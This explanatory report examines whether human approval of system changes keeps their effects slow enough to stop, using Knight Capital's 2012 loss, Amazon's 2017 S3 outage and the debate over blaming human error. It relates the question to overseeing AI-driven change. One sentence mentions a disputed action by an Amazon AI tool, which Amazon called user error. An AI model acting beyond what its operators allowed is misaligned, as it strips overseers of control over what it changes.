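# Human approval and changes that spread faster than anyone could respond, 2012 to 2026

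## How a change is approved, released and spread

Change approval means that a person or a process authorises a change to a computer system before it takes effect. Most organisations with large systems have a procedure for this. According to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, they use it to reduce the risk of changes and to satisfy compliance rules, which typically require evidence that someone authorised each change.

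Between 2012 and 2026, several large outages and one trading loss began with changes that a person or an established process had let through. The effects then spread faster than people could stop them. Whether human approval of each change keeps its effects slow enough for people to respond depends on when the approval happens and what happens afterwards. The same question bears on proposals to hold AI-driven change to a human working pace.

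### From writing to rollback

An engineer writes a change, software tests it, and usually a colleague reads it. Once approved, the change is installed on the live machines. Release is the moment it takes effect, which can come later. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes installing software with a new feature switched off, so that customers do not see it, and turning the feature on afterwards. From release onwards, people or software monitor the system for errors and slow responses. If these get worse, the remedy is rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change.

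In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) reprinted an account by Clare Liguori, one of its engineers, of how the company releases its own changes. A member of the team that owns the service must review and approve the code, and the pipeline, the software that moves a change through each stage of release, blocks anything unreviewed. No engineer has to approve the change again. The pipeline builds it, tries it in several test environments and then puts it on "one box", a single machine or similarly small unit that typically serves no more than a tenth of the requests in its area. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline restores the old version, often before the engineer on call has started investigating.

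A change that gets this far goes first to a region with little traffic, then to a busy one where customers are likely to use all of the new code, then to several regions at a time. The pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours or more after each later region or group of regions. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

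A staged rollout releases a change to a small part of a system first, and to the rest only if that part stays healthy. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of a system, or how many users, one faulty change can affect. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the small first part a canary, after the birds that miners carried. In its example, a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives would cause 20% of all requests to fail if it were released everywhere, but only 1% if it received 5% of the traffic. Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in both cases, so the reduction comes entirely from exposing less traffic to the fault.

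The smaller exposure also makes faults harder to notice. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise, so engineers may miss a fault unless they measure the canary separately from the rest.

### Four things called approval

"Approved" can describe at least four arrangements, and the person deciding sees something different in each.

An operator may have the authority to run a command without asking for approval. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, the university's guide to changes in its IT services, has a category of "standard" changes, which are routine and low-risk, and which staff can make without a new assessment each time. Someone has already approved the procedure, so only the operator needs to see the particular command before it runs.

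A second reviewer is a person, other than the author or operator, who checks a change before release. Regulators often require one and call this segregation of duties, which DORA explains as a rule that no individual should control a process from end to end. The reviewer normally works from the change itself. A sample checklist from AWS also requires the author to answer questions about what comes later, such as whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team can easily roll it back.

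A change advisory board is a committee that approves or refuses changes to an organisation's live systems. At the University of Central Florida, UCF IT's *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) gives this job to senior leaders, who weigh each proposal's known risks against its benefits and need at least half of the voting members for a quorum. The board also approves standard changes in advance. The US federal catalogue of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes such boards among the processes for managing configuration changes. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* says the board meets weekly, so a proposal that just misses one meeting can wait most of a week for the next. This wait delays the start of a change but does not affect how fast it spreads afterwards.

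Finally, an automated check can approve a change in place of a person. Metro State notes that ITIL 4, widely used guidance on running IT services, encourages organisations to authorise changes through peer review or automated testing to keep up their pace, with the board giving expert advice on high-impact cases. Meta, Facebook's owner, has gone a long way in this direction. Its paper *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a tool called AutoCanary. When an engineer edits a setting, the tool looks up which services read that setting, tries the new value on some of the machines of each enrolled service, and compares their health with that of the others. If any service does worse, the tool blocks the change. The change has already taken effect on the test machines by then, so AutoCanary is both a staged rollout and an approval for the remaining machines only.

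Automated approvers sometimes reject safe changes and sometimes approve harmful ones. Every check occasionally fails a safe change, and a change must pass all of them, so each added check makes a wrongful rejection more likely. In Meta's hypothetical example, a safe change passes three checks 86% of the time. With three more checks the figure falls to 23%, and removing the most erratic of the six raises it to 76%. Meta now measures how often each check fails wrongly by running it on a setting that no program reads, which cannot break anything, and skips the checks that fail this test too often. Skipping checks reduces coverage, and Meta knows of one large problem since then that a skipped check might have caught.

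### Why settings travel faster than code

A configuration change alters the settings or data that a program reads, but not its code. The program is already running on every machine, so nobody has to build or reinstall anything, and a new value can take effect as soon as it arrives. The control plane, the part of a system that configures and directs the parts serving users, delivers these values. If it can send a value to every machine at once, a faulty value can break them all at the same time.

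Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, long released new code in stages. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), the code went first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to customers on the free plan, then to a growing share of everyone else. A new security rule, however, reached 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare calls this speed "a feature" because it lets the company respond quickly when attackers find a new weakness.

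Meta had built a similar system. According to *Limiting the Blast Radius*, a setting reaches all of Meta's servers in a few seconds, and the company makes more than 100,000 configuration changes a day, many of them automated. At one minute each, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to approve a single day's changes. As a final safeguard, Meta can apply a new setting to one randomly chosen data-centre region, out of more than 20, and watch it for ten minutes. Meta can lose a whole region without users noticing. On one occasion an engineer set a timeout too low and broke logins throughout the test region, but the check caught the fault before the change spread further.

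Yet at the start of 2024 only about 5% of configuration changes went through this test. Some months later the share was above 15%, but Meta does not expect ever to reach 100%, because some changes cannot wait. A security setting that takes effect late leaves systems unprotected in the meantime, and settings that add machines or redirect traffic have to follow demand closely, or the machines overload. Many older systems were also designed for new settings to arrive everywhere at the same moment, and engineers had to rework them before they could tolerate a delay.

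Settings are not safer to change than code. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems, the accounts engineers write after an incident, and reports that new program versions triggered 37% of outages between 2010 and 2017 and configuration changes triggered 31%. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* requires both kinds of change to go out in stages except in an emergency. It also recommends that a system which receives suspect new data keep its previous configuration until a human approves the new one. That person has time to think, because the change does not spread while they decide.

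After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare judged that near-instant delivery of changes is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By May 2026 it had moved most of its internal configuration changes to staged rollout with automatic rollback. Urgent fixes are harder to handle this way. For changes such as security fixes, AWS lets a team shorten the waits between stages but not skip any stage. Its most senior engineers must first examine the change and its urgency, and people then watch the rollout as it happens.

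### A simple model of the harm

A small formula, offered purely as an illustration, separates what approval affects from what it leaves alone:

Expected harm per change = p(1 − c) × the smaller of r × (Td + Tr) and N

p is the chance that a change is faulty and c is the share of faults that approval catches, so p(1 − c) is the chance that a change is faulty and gets through. The rest of the formula is the number of machines such a change reaches. It spreads to r machines a minute until people or software detect the fault, which takes Td minutes, and stop it, which takes another Tr minutes. It can't reach more than N machines, the size of the fleet.

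Approval raises c and delays the start, but it doesn't change r, Td or Tr. A careful reviewer may well refuse a change that lacks monitoring or a way to roll it back, but then the monitoring and rollback, rather than the approval itself, shorten the incident.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 changes to a fleet of 100,000 machines, and 1% of the changes are faulty. Each change spreads to 50,000 machines a minute, and detecting a fault takes five minutes. Any faulty change that is released therefore reaches every machine in two minutes, three minutes before anyone knows about the fault. The organisation could add an approval step that catches 70% of faults, release each change to 1% of the machines first and wait long enough to detect a fault before continuing, or do both.

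| Safeguard | Faults released | Machines each fault reaches | Machine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Approval only | 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| First stage only | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Approval alone would have to catch 99% of faults to do as well as the first stage alone. In this example, it makes disasters rarer but no smaller or slower. Faster human reactions do not help much either. Cutting detection from five minutes to three saves no machines, because the change has already reached all of them by then. If anything, the table overstates the value of approval, because it counts each lost machine equally. A service that loses 1,000 of its 100,000 machines can usually shift their work to the rest, which is impossible if it loses all of them.

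The figures for the first stage assume that every fault appears there, but many do not. Google points out that slow responses may appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour can miss them. Some measurements also need a larger sample or more time to reveal a fault. For much the same reason, AWS makes its pipelines wait for a minimum number of requests as well as a number of hours. Some faults stay hidden through an entire staged rollout. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. That leaves most incidents unprevented, but the figure does not directly measure how many faulty changes a first stage exposes, because incidents have other causes besides releases.

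The model's result is sensitive to how many faults the first stage exposes. If only five of the ten faults show up there and the other five reach the whole fleet, a first stage without approval leaves 505,000 machine failures, which is worse than approval alone. The first stage has to expose about 71% of faults to do better than approval alone. With both safeguards, the total depends on which seven faults the reviewers catch. If they catch all five that the first stage would miss, the remaining three stop at the first stage and 3,000 machines fail. If they catch the five that the first stage would have exposed, three of the others reach the whole fleet and 300,000 machines fail, the same as with approval alone.

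## Knight Capital's 45-minute trading loss in 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a technician had installed a software change on only seven of eight servers. In about 45 minutes the firm's computers built up billions of dollars' worth of unwanted share positions. Knight accounted for around a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

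### A router with old code in it

The change was to SMARS, Knight's order router, which sent orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Other parts of Knight's system passed it "parent" orders, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares. SMARS then sent out one or more "child" orders, perhaps ten of 100 shares each, depending on how many shares were available and where. It had to track how much of the parent order had been filled, or it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

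The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, a trading scheme for individual investors' orders, on 1 August. The SEC had approved the scheme only four weeks earlier. Knight wrote new code for its order router, SMARS, so that its customers could take part. To mark the orders the new code should handle, the programmers reused a flag, a marker set to yes or no, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

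Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the flag could still start it. Knight planned to replace Power Peg with the new code, so that the same flag would start the new function.

By then Power Peg no longer worked properly. It had relied on a counter that added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything started Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely. Engineers call a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise a latent defect, and this one went untriggered for seven years.

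### Installed in stages, released all at once

On 27 July Knight began installing the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. One technician did not copy it to the last of the eight SMARS servers, which therefore kept Power Peg and lacked the new function. No second technician checked the installation, and nobody at Knight realised that the eighth server still had the old code. The SEC found that no written procedure required a second check. The SMARS group had no written procedures for installing code, although other groups at Knight did.

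Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but this did not provide the protection of a staged rollout. The new function had nothing to do until the exchange's scheme opened on 1 August, so the days in between gave Knight no evidence of how its servers would treat the new orders. When the scheme opened, flagged orders could reach all eight servers at once. Knight later did not distinguish the installation from the release. In a filing reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm attributed the loss to "the installation that day of trading software". By the SEC's dates, the installation had begun five days earlier, and the release happened that day.

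A true staged rollout, with one server handling the new orders before the others did, might still have missed the fault at first, because only one of the eight servers was faulty. But when the faulty server's turn came, engineers would have been watching it and would have known what they had just switched on, so they could have switched it off again.

### Ninety-seven emails

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent orders for the new scheme that were meant for pre-market trading. As SMARS processed these orders, starting at 8:01, an internal system sent automatic emails to a group of Knight staff. The 97 emails sent before the opening referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

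Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem. Yet they named the program and the function at fault. Someone who read one and knew that Power Peg was supposed to be gone would have had good reason to check the servers, and up to 89 minutes to do so.

### What happened after the opening

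When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, buying or selling more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

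Knight's trading was heavy enough to move prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight's senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in the "33 Account", so most of the 45 minutes went on finding the cause and stopping it. The account temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because it collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show account limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy,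 and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The team tried a rollback, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag, which they had not carried before the new scheme began, and the flag now started Power Peg on those seven servers too. The SEC found that the rollback made the problem worse, though its order does not say how much of the loss came afterward.

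After stopping SMARS, Knight still had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold. On 2 August it announced that it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, about 7% of the value of the positions.

### The $2 million limit

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in the 33 Account, but no program enforced it. By the end of the incident, the unwanted long and short positions together came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

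Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in roughly 0.8 seconds. The real pace was probably uneven, but even at a tenth of the average the account would have reached the limit in about eight seconds. If someone had noticed the problem at once and taken one minute to cut the connection, the account would have reached about $148 million at the average pace.

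A faster human response would still have greatly reduced the loss. The earlier model counted affected machines, and its example fault reached the whole fleet before anyone could detect it. Knight's losses kept growing for as long as the orders continued, by an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss had grown steadily and staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million. The firm might have survived that, but only an automatic limit could have kept the positions near $2 million.

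Knight's systems automatically checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, its order router. The 212 customer orders were valid at that point, and the fault arose later, inside SMARS. SMARS had a control that kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened and meant for the exchange's opening auction, which included the 212. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

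### A missing check and a missing limit

The SEC faulted both the installation and the lack of limits. It concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. The software engineer John Allspaw criticised this reasoning. The SEC also found that the emails could have prevented the loss if Knight had included them in its monitoring, and that retesting the counter in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped when it should. It found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market, which made the other failings more serious.

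A second technician's check would have taken little effort and probably would have caught the error, provided the technician compared all eight servers to confirm that they were running the same version. A colleague who reviewed only the new code, as reviewers usually do, would have found nothing wrong, because the code did not show that a server had been missed. Comparing the servers takes little judgement, and software can do it as well as a person.

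Such a check would also have left part of the danger in place. Knight could have installed the code correctly on all eight servers, then removed it some weeks later because of an unrelated bug. If the old version still contained Power Peg and flagged orders were still arriving, all eight servers would then have started sending unlimited orders. Seven of them did so on 1 August because Knight had removed the new code from them.

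An automatic limit at the router does not depend on anyone foreseeing the particular mistake. Knight could have learned this from an earlier loss. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on the Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response it restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised these measures as too narrow, because Knight did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders whatever their source. Neither the new checklist item nor an additional check of how engineers installed code would have prevented both the 2011 and 2012 losses.

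No second person reviewed and approved Knight's installation, so we can't learn from this case how often a second reviewer would catch such a mistake. It is better evidence of the limits of human intervention, because people watched the symptoms for 45 minutes and could not stop the trading in time.

### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which was meant to prevent this kind of accident. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011.

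The rule requires "reasonably designed" controls that block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC interpreted the rule's general duty to manage risk as also covering how a broker installs new code.

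Knight had several sign-offs on its controls. Its compliance department assessed them before the rule took effect and found them adequate. A senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve later reviews, and a compliance analyst was supposed to check that work twice a year. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, after eight senior employees had signed their own.

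These approvals failed. The initial assessment mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither it nor the later reviews considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, and nobody addressed the fact that PMON could not block an order. The certification confirmed that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required it to confirm that the firm's controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and everyone who signed believed that the firm was following the rule.

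### What changed afterwards

The loss nearly destroyed the firm. On 6 August Knight raised $400 million by selling investors preferred shares that they could convert into about 73% of its ordinary stock. Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it, and that without the money the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its ability to keep operating. Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

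In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed and installed software, how its order routers worked and how it responded to incidents. The consultant's remit included linking firm-wide limits to order entry so that they applied automatically, before any trade took place.

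Existing safeguards in the wider market had helped somewhat. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes a statement by the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, that recently adopted circuit breakers had halted trading in individual stocks whose prices swung sharply. Because the breakers responded to prices, nobody had to find the cause first.

Schapiro also asked her staff to speed up work on new rules for the computer systems of exchanges and other trading venues. The rules could make long-standing policies binding, according to Bloomberg's *Knight Losses Spur Tighter Automated Trading Rules* (2012). The day she announced this, the SEC called a public meeting on trading technology, which it held that October. Several participants and commenters supported "kill switches", which would let an exchange stop accepting a firm's orders once they passed a set limit. The idea has since come up again in connection with AI.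 Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, doubts that a human can realistically oversee every action of an AI agent.

The new rules became Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI. Knight's loss was one of several causes. When the SEC (2013) proposed the regulation, it cited the sudden market crash of May 2010, the troubled stock-market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS, and the closure of the exchanges during Superstorm Sandy. It mentioned Knight as the event that led to the technology meeting. A government watchdog had recommended mandatory standards as early as 2004, so Knight's loss seems to have sped up the regulation more than it inspired it.

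More failures followed before the SEC adopted the final version, two of them from changes that operators had not fully released. The SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) recounts that the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened more than three hours late one day in April 2013, after preparatory work for a later change triggered a design flaw in its messaging system. That September, a limited rollout of software upgrades at the service that distributes options prices halted options trading for about 20 minutes. A partial release does not limit the harm if the rest of the system depends on the part that fails.

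Regulation SCI took effect in February 2015. It requires exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading venues and market data processors to have written policies for keeping their systems reliable, to test their backup plans and to have their systems reviewed every year. They must also report serious problems to the SEC and send it quarterly reports of completed, current and planned system changes. The regulation does not require the SEC to approve these changes.

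Regulation SCI does not apply to brokers in general, so it would not have covered the part of Knight's business that failed. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's commentary written while the regulation was still a proposal, noted that several of the SEC's findings against Knight resembled the requirements proposed for exchanges. These findings included the lack of a second technician and of any way to halt a malfunctioning system. The SEC had asked for comments on whether to include brokers and decided not to. When it adopted the regulation, two of its commissioners said that more work was needed, according to SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*.

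In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to a broader range of key market participants, according to LexBlog's *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (2025). The SEC withdrew this and more than a dozen other proposals in June 2025, in a notice published as *Regulation Best Execution* (2025). The main safeguard for a broker in Knight's position is still the market access rule, which was already in force when the loss occurred.

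## Amazon S3 in 2017 and the dispute over human error

On 28 February 2017 an Amazon employee entered part of a command incorrectly and caused an outage of about four hours in S3, a service that stores files for other companies' websites and apps. Thousands of websites relied on it. The outage affected only one of Amazon's regions, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia.

The employee was authorized to run the command and was following an established procedure. As at Knight, no program enforced a limit that would have contained the mistake. The outage became a familiar example in an older dispute over whether someone should answer for an error that causes an accident, or whether the error is mainly evidence of a badly designed system.

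### One wrong input

According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the S3 team was investigating why the service's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, a team member ran a command to remove a small number of servers from a subsystem that billing used. One input was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. The index recorded the location of every file in the region, and S3 could not retrieve, list, store or delete files without it. The placement subsystem allocated space for new files and needed the index to work. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

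S3 took four hours and 17 minutes to return to normal. The table combines Amazon's times with a measurement by ThousandEyes (2017), a company that monitors internet services from outside.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:37 a.m. | The employee runs the command |
| 9:40 a.m. | ThousandEyes measures the start of a complete outage |
| 11:37 a.m. | Amazon can update each service's status on its public status page again |
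| 12:26 p.m. | The index has enough capacity to start retrieving, listing and deleting files |
| 1:18 p.m. | The index recovers fully |
| 1:54 p.m. | The placement subsystem recovers, and S3 works normally |

Amazon did not publish when its engineers noticed the problem, but S3 had stopped working within about three minutes. After that, faster detection would have done little to shorten the outage, because both subsystems already needed a restart. Amazon had designed them to keep working when they lost a significant number of servers, and its staff removed servers routinely. But it had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously. The restart, which included checks that the index's records were intact, took longer than Amazon expected. The simple model of harm includes the number of machines that a fault reaches but not the time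 needed to repair them, which made up nearly all of Amazon's outage.

Amazon mentioned no second reviewer and no approval beyond the operator's own authority. It also did not publish what the tool displayed before it acted, or whether that included the number of servers it would remove. A colleague checking the command would probably have needed that number to recognise the danger, since a wrong input can look much like a right one.

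### Why one region's failure spread so far

Many of Amazon's other services stored data in S3. While it was down, customers in the region had trouble starting new virtual machines, using disk volumes that needed data from an S3 backup, and running code on Lambda, Amazon's on-demand computing service. ThousandEyes also found problems with databases and with the load balancers that distribute traffic among servers. A company that had not chosen to use S3 could therefore still lose service.

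Amazon was the largest cloud provider in the United States, and CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reported trouble at thousands of websites and apps. IBTimes UK listed Slack, Trello and the SEC's website among them. Down Detector, which people use to check whether other sites are working, also had problems. SiliconANGLE's same-day report was headlined *Nearly 5-hour Amazon Web Services outage highlights dependence on one cloud giant* (2017).

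Amazon's program for updating the public status page also relied on S3, so for two hours staff could not mark individual services as faulty. They posted on Twitter and put a banner on the page instead.

### A lower limit in the tool

King (2017) wrote in Fortune, in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, that a typo was enough to bring down the internet. Amazon focused on the tool, which had let the employee remove too much capacity too quickly. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar gaps, but announced no additional approval step. Years later, the company called an AI tool's disputed action "user error".

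Both changes affect parts of the model that approval does not. Slower removal reduces r, the rate at which a mistake spreads, and gives people time to notice it. The minimum reduces N, the most that a mistake can reach. It works just as well whether the wrong number comes from a typing error, a misunderstanding or a faulty script, but only if someone has set the minimum correctly and staff have no other tool that bypasses it.

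Amazon also worked on recovery. It had been dividing its services into small partitions, which it calls cells, so that a fault affects fewer customers and engineers can practise restarting each part. The S3 team had planned to divide the index further later in 2017 but started immediately after the outage. Amazon also spread the program behind its status page across several regions.

### The case for holding people to account

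People who run or approve changes to large systems can harm others who had no say in the decision and no way to check it. If nobody has to answer for these decisions, the people making them have less reason to insist on evidence, and customers suffer from their mistakes. This applies especially to anyone who signs off a change, because they usually have time to ask questions and the authority to refuse, while an operator can make a slip in a second.

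The speed of modern systems can strengthen this argument, because the care people take beforehand matters more if nobody can intervene in time after a fault occurs. In a statement quoted by WilmerHale after the Knight settlement, Andrew Ceresney, co-director of enforcement at the SEC, cited the rapid pace of trading and the potential damage from failed controls as reasons to hold brokers to high standards.

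A British case shows this kind of accountability in practice. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform that immediately began to fail. All of its branches had problems, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in April 2023. He had assured the board that TSB's main supplier was ready for the move without first making sure the bank had enough evidence from the supplier.

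The PRA punished Abarca under a rule that, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains, requires a senior manager to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business he is responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. It found that he had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability to do the work, and had not thought hard enough about whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. A manager who had done both would have had a defence even if the migration had still failed.

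The case is less useful for judging whether such penalties prevent failures. Abarca's fine came five years after the migration and was reduced by 30% because he settled. TSB had already paid customers £32.7 million in compensation and been fined £48.65 million by two regulators, so his share of the cost was small. One fine is too little to tell whether other executives now ask their suppliers harder questions. Regulators also have little reason to examine a migration that goes well, even if someone approved it on equally thin evidence.

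### Error as the start of an inquiry

The other side of the dispute draws on research into accidents in medicine, aviation and industry. The psychologist James Reason distinguished a "person approach", which blames whoever was closest to the error, from a "system approach", which looks at everything that contributed to it. According to *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, the system approach assumes that people are fallible and that even the best organisations should expect errors.

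Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes two kinds of hole: active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technology. At Amazon, the wrong input was the active failure. The latent failures included a tool that enforced no minimum capacity, an index that nobody had fully restarted for years, and a status page that depended on the service it was supposed to report on.

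Blaming the employee would have left all of these in place. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* cites Reason's observation that blaming individuals is easier and more satisfying than blaming institutions. The paper also warns that separating an unsafe act from its context makes it very hard to find the traps that cause people to repeat it.

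Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* that large systems always contain many faults, most of them harmless by themselves, and that a disaster needs several to combine. Since the disaster requires all of those faults, he considered it "fundamentally wrong" to name one as the root cause. He also described every action by an operator as a gamble, which looks reckless after a failure even if it has often worked for the same operator before. Amazon's staff had removed servers many times before with good results.

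Cook was sceptical of most remedies for human error because he thought they did little good and made the system more complicated. He argued that they usually obstruct the last action before the accident, although the same combination of faults is very unlikely to recur. The SEC made a similar criticism of Knight's response to its 2011 loss. But Cook's essay contains only general propositions, without data, and Amazon's capacity minimum is a partial counterexample. It obstructs the last action before the accident, but it also stops a whole class of mistakes and appears to add little complexity.

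Experimental evidence suggests that people choose human-focused remedies too readily. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim asked participants how to respond to an accident. Many of those who had first completed an "if only" thought about it chose to correct human behaviour, even in a setting where such remedies did not otherwise appeal. People tend to imagine a human action going differently, and this influences the remedy they choose. An earlier version of the research, *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998), described the result as a fallacy that leads decision makers to futile remedies.

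Many software companies have adopted blameless postmortems, in which the people involved explain what they did and why, without fear of punishment. Some participants apply the ban on "if only" statements even to praise. In a fictional meeting in O'Reilly's *The Timeline*, one engineer praises another for not installing a security patch without testing it, and a colleague objects that this, too, describes something that did not happen.

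### What "could have averted" proves

In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, the software engineer John Allspaw (2013) went through much of the SEC's order on Knight paragraph by paragraph. He did not object to the SEC comparing the firm's conduct with the rules, which is a regulator's job. He objected to engineers reading the order as a postmortem. A postmortem has to explain how an event happened, as the people closest to the work understood it, before it can recommend anything.

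Allspaw objected mainly to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. He quoted the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who argue that such statements describe a world the participants never saw. People do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they know at the time. Investigators who know the outcome find the warning signs more obvious than they were, an effect called hindsight bias. They also tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. Allspaw asked readers whether they would have thought Knight equally careless if it had lost only $1,000.

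The SEC's best-known counterfactual is that a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. Allspaw did not discuss that sentence, but his argument applies to it. The claim is true but incomplete, because the missing check was only one of the conditions on which the loss depended.

But "could have" would be true whether a check works one time in ten or nine times in ten, so it gives no value for c, the share of faults that approval catches. It also doesn't explain why the technician believed the job was finished. Allspaw wanted to know what gave him that confidence, perhaps a dashboard or another signal from the installation process. The answer could change the remedy, because if a tool had wrongly reported success on all eight servers, a second technician reading the same report would have approved the installation too.

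The SEC made similar claims about the 97 emails and about retesting Power Peg in 2005, so the claim about the double-check doesn't single it out as the thing to fix. By the same reasoning, Knight could have averted the loss by deleting Power Peg in 2003 or by choosing a new flag. All of these claims can be true at once because, as Cook points out, a failure can have several causes that are each necessary but not sufficient. Choosing among the remedies requires comparing how many other failures each would prevent, how reliably, and at what cost. An enforced limit on Knight's positions does better on those criteria than a double-check.

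Allspaw's argument is weaker on prevention, because a check can be worth having even if it is imperfect. He argued that no review of code or its installation "guarantees" safety, citing the engineer Nancy Leveson, who led a review of the Space Shuttle's software in 1992. NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain that code, and it still had worrying gaps.

Any recommendation also depends on a counterfactual. When Amazon announced that its new safeguards would prevent a similar event, it implied that they would have prevented this one. The experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that the danger is in stopping at the first "if only", which usually concerns a person. Investigators might do better to write down a dozen counterfactuals, including some about tools, schedules and limits, than to ban them.

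In the comments below Allspaw's post, a reader who signed himself JC made the stronger objection that the SEC was not inventing a standard after the event, because the market access rule already existed. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about which limits were "appropriate". That is probably true, but Knight had not enforced even the $2 million limit it chose for itself. Hindsight bias is a poor explanation for a judgement based on a rule and a limit that both existed before the loss.

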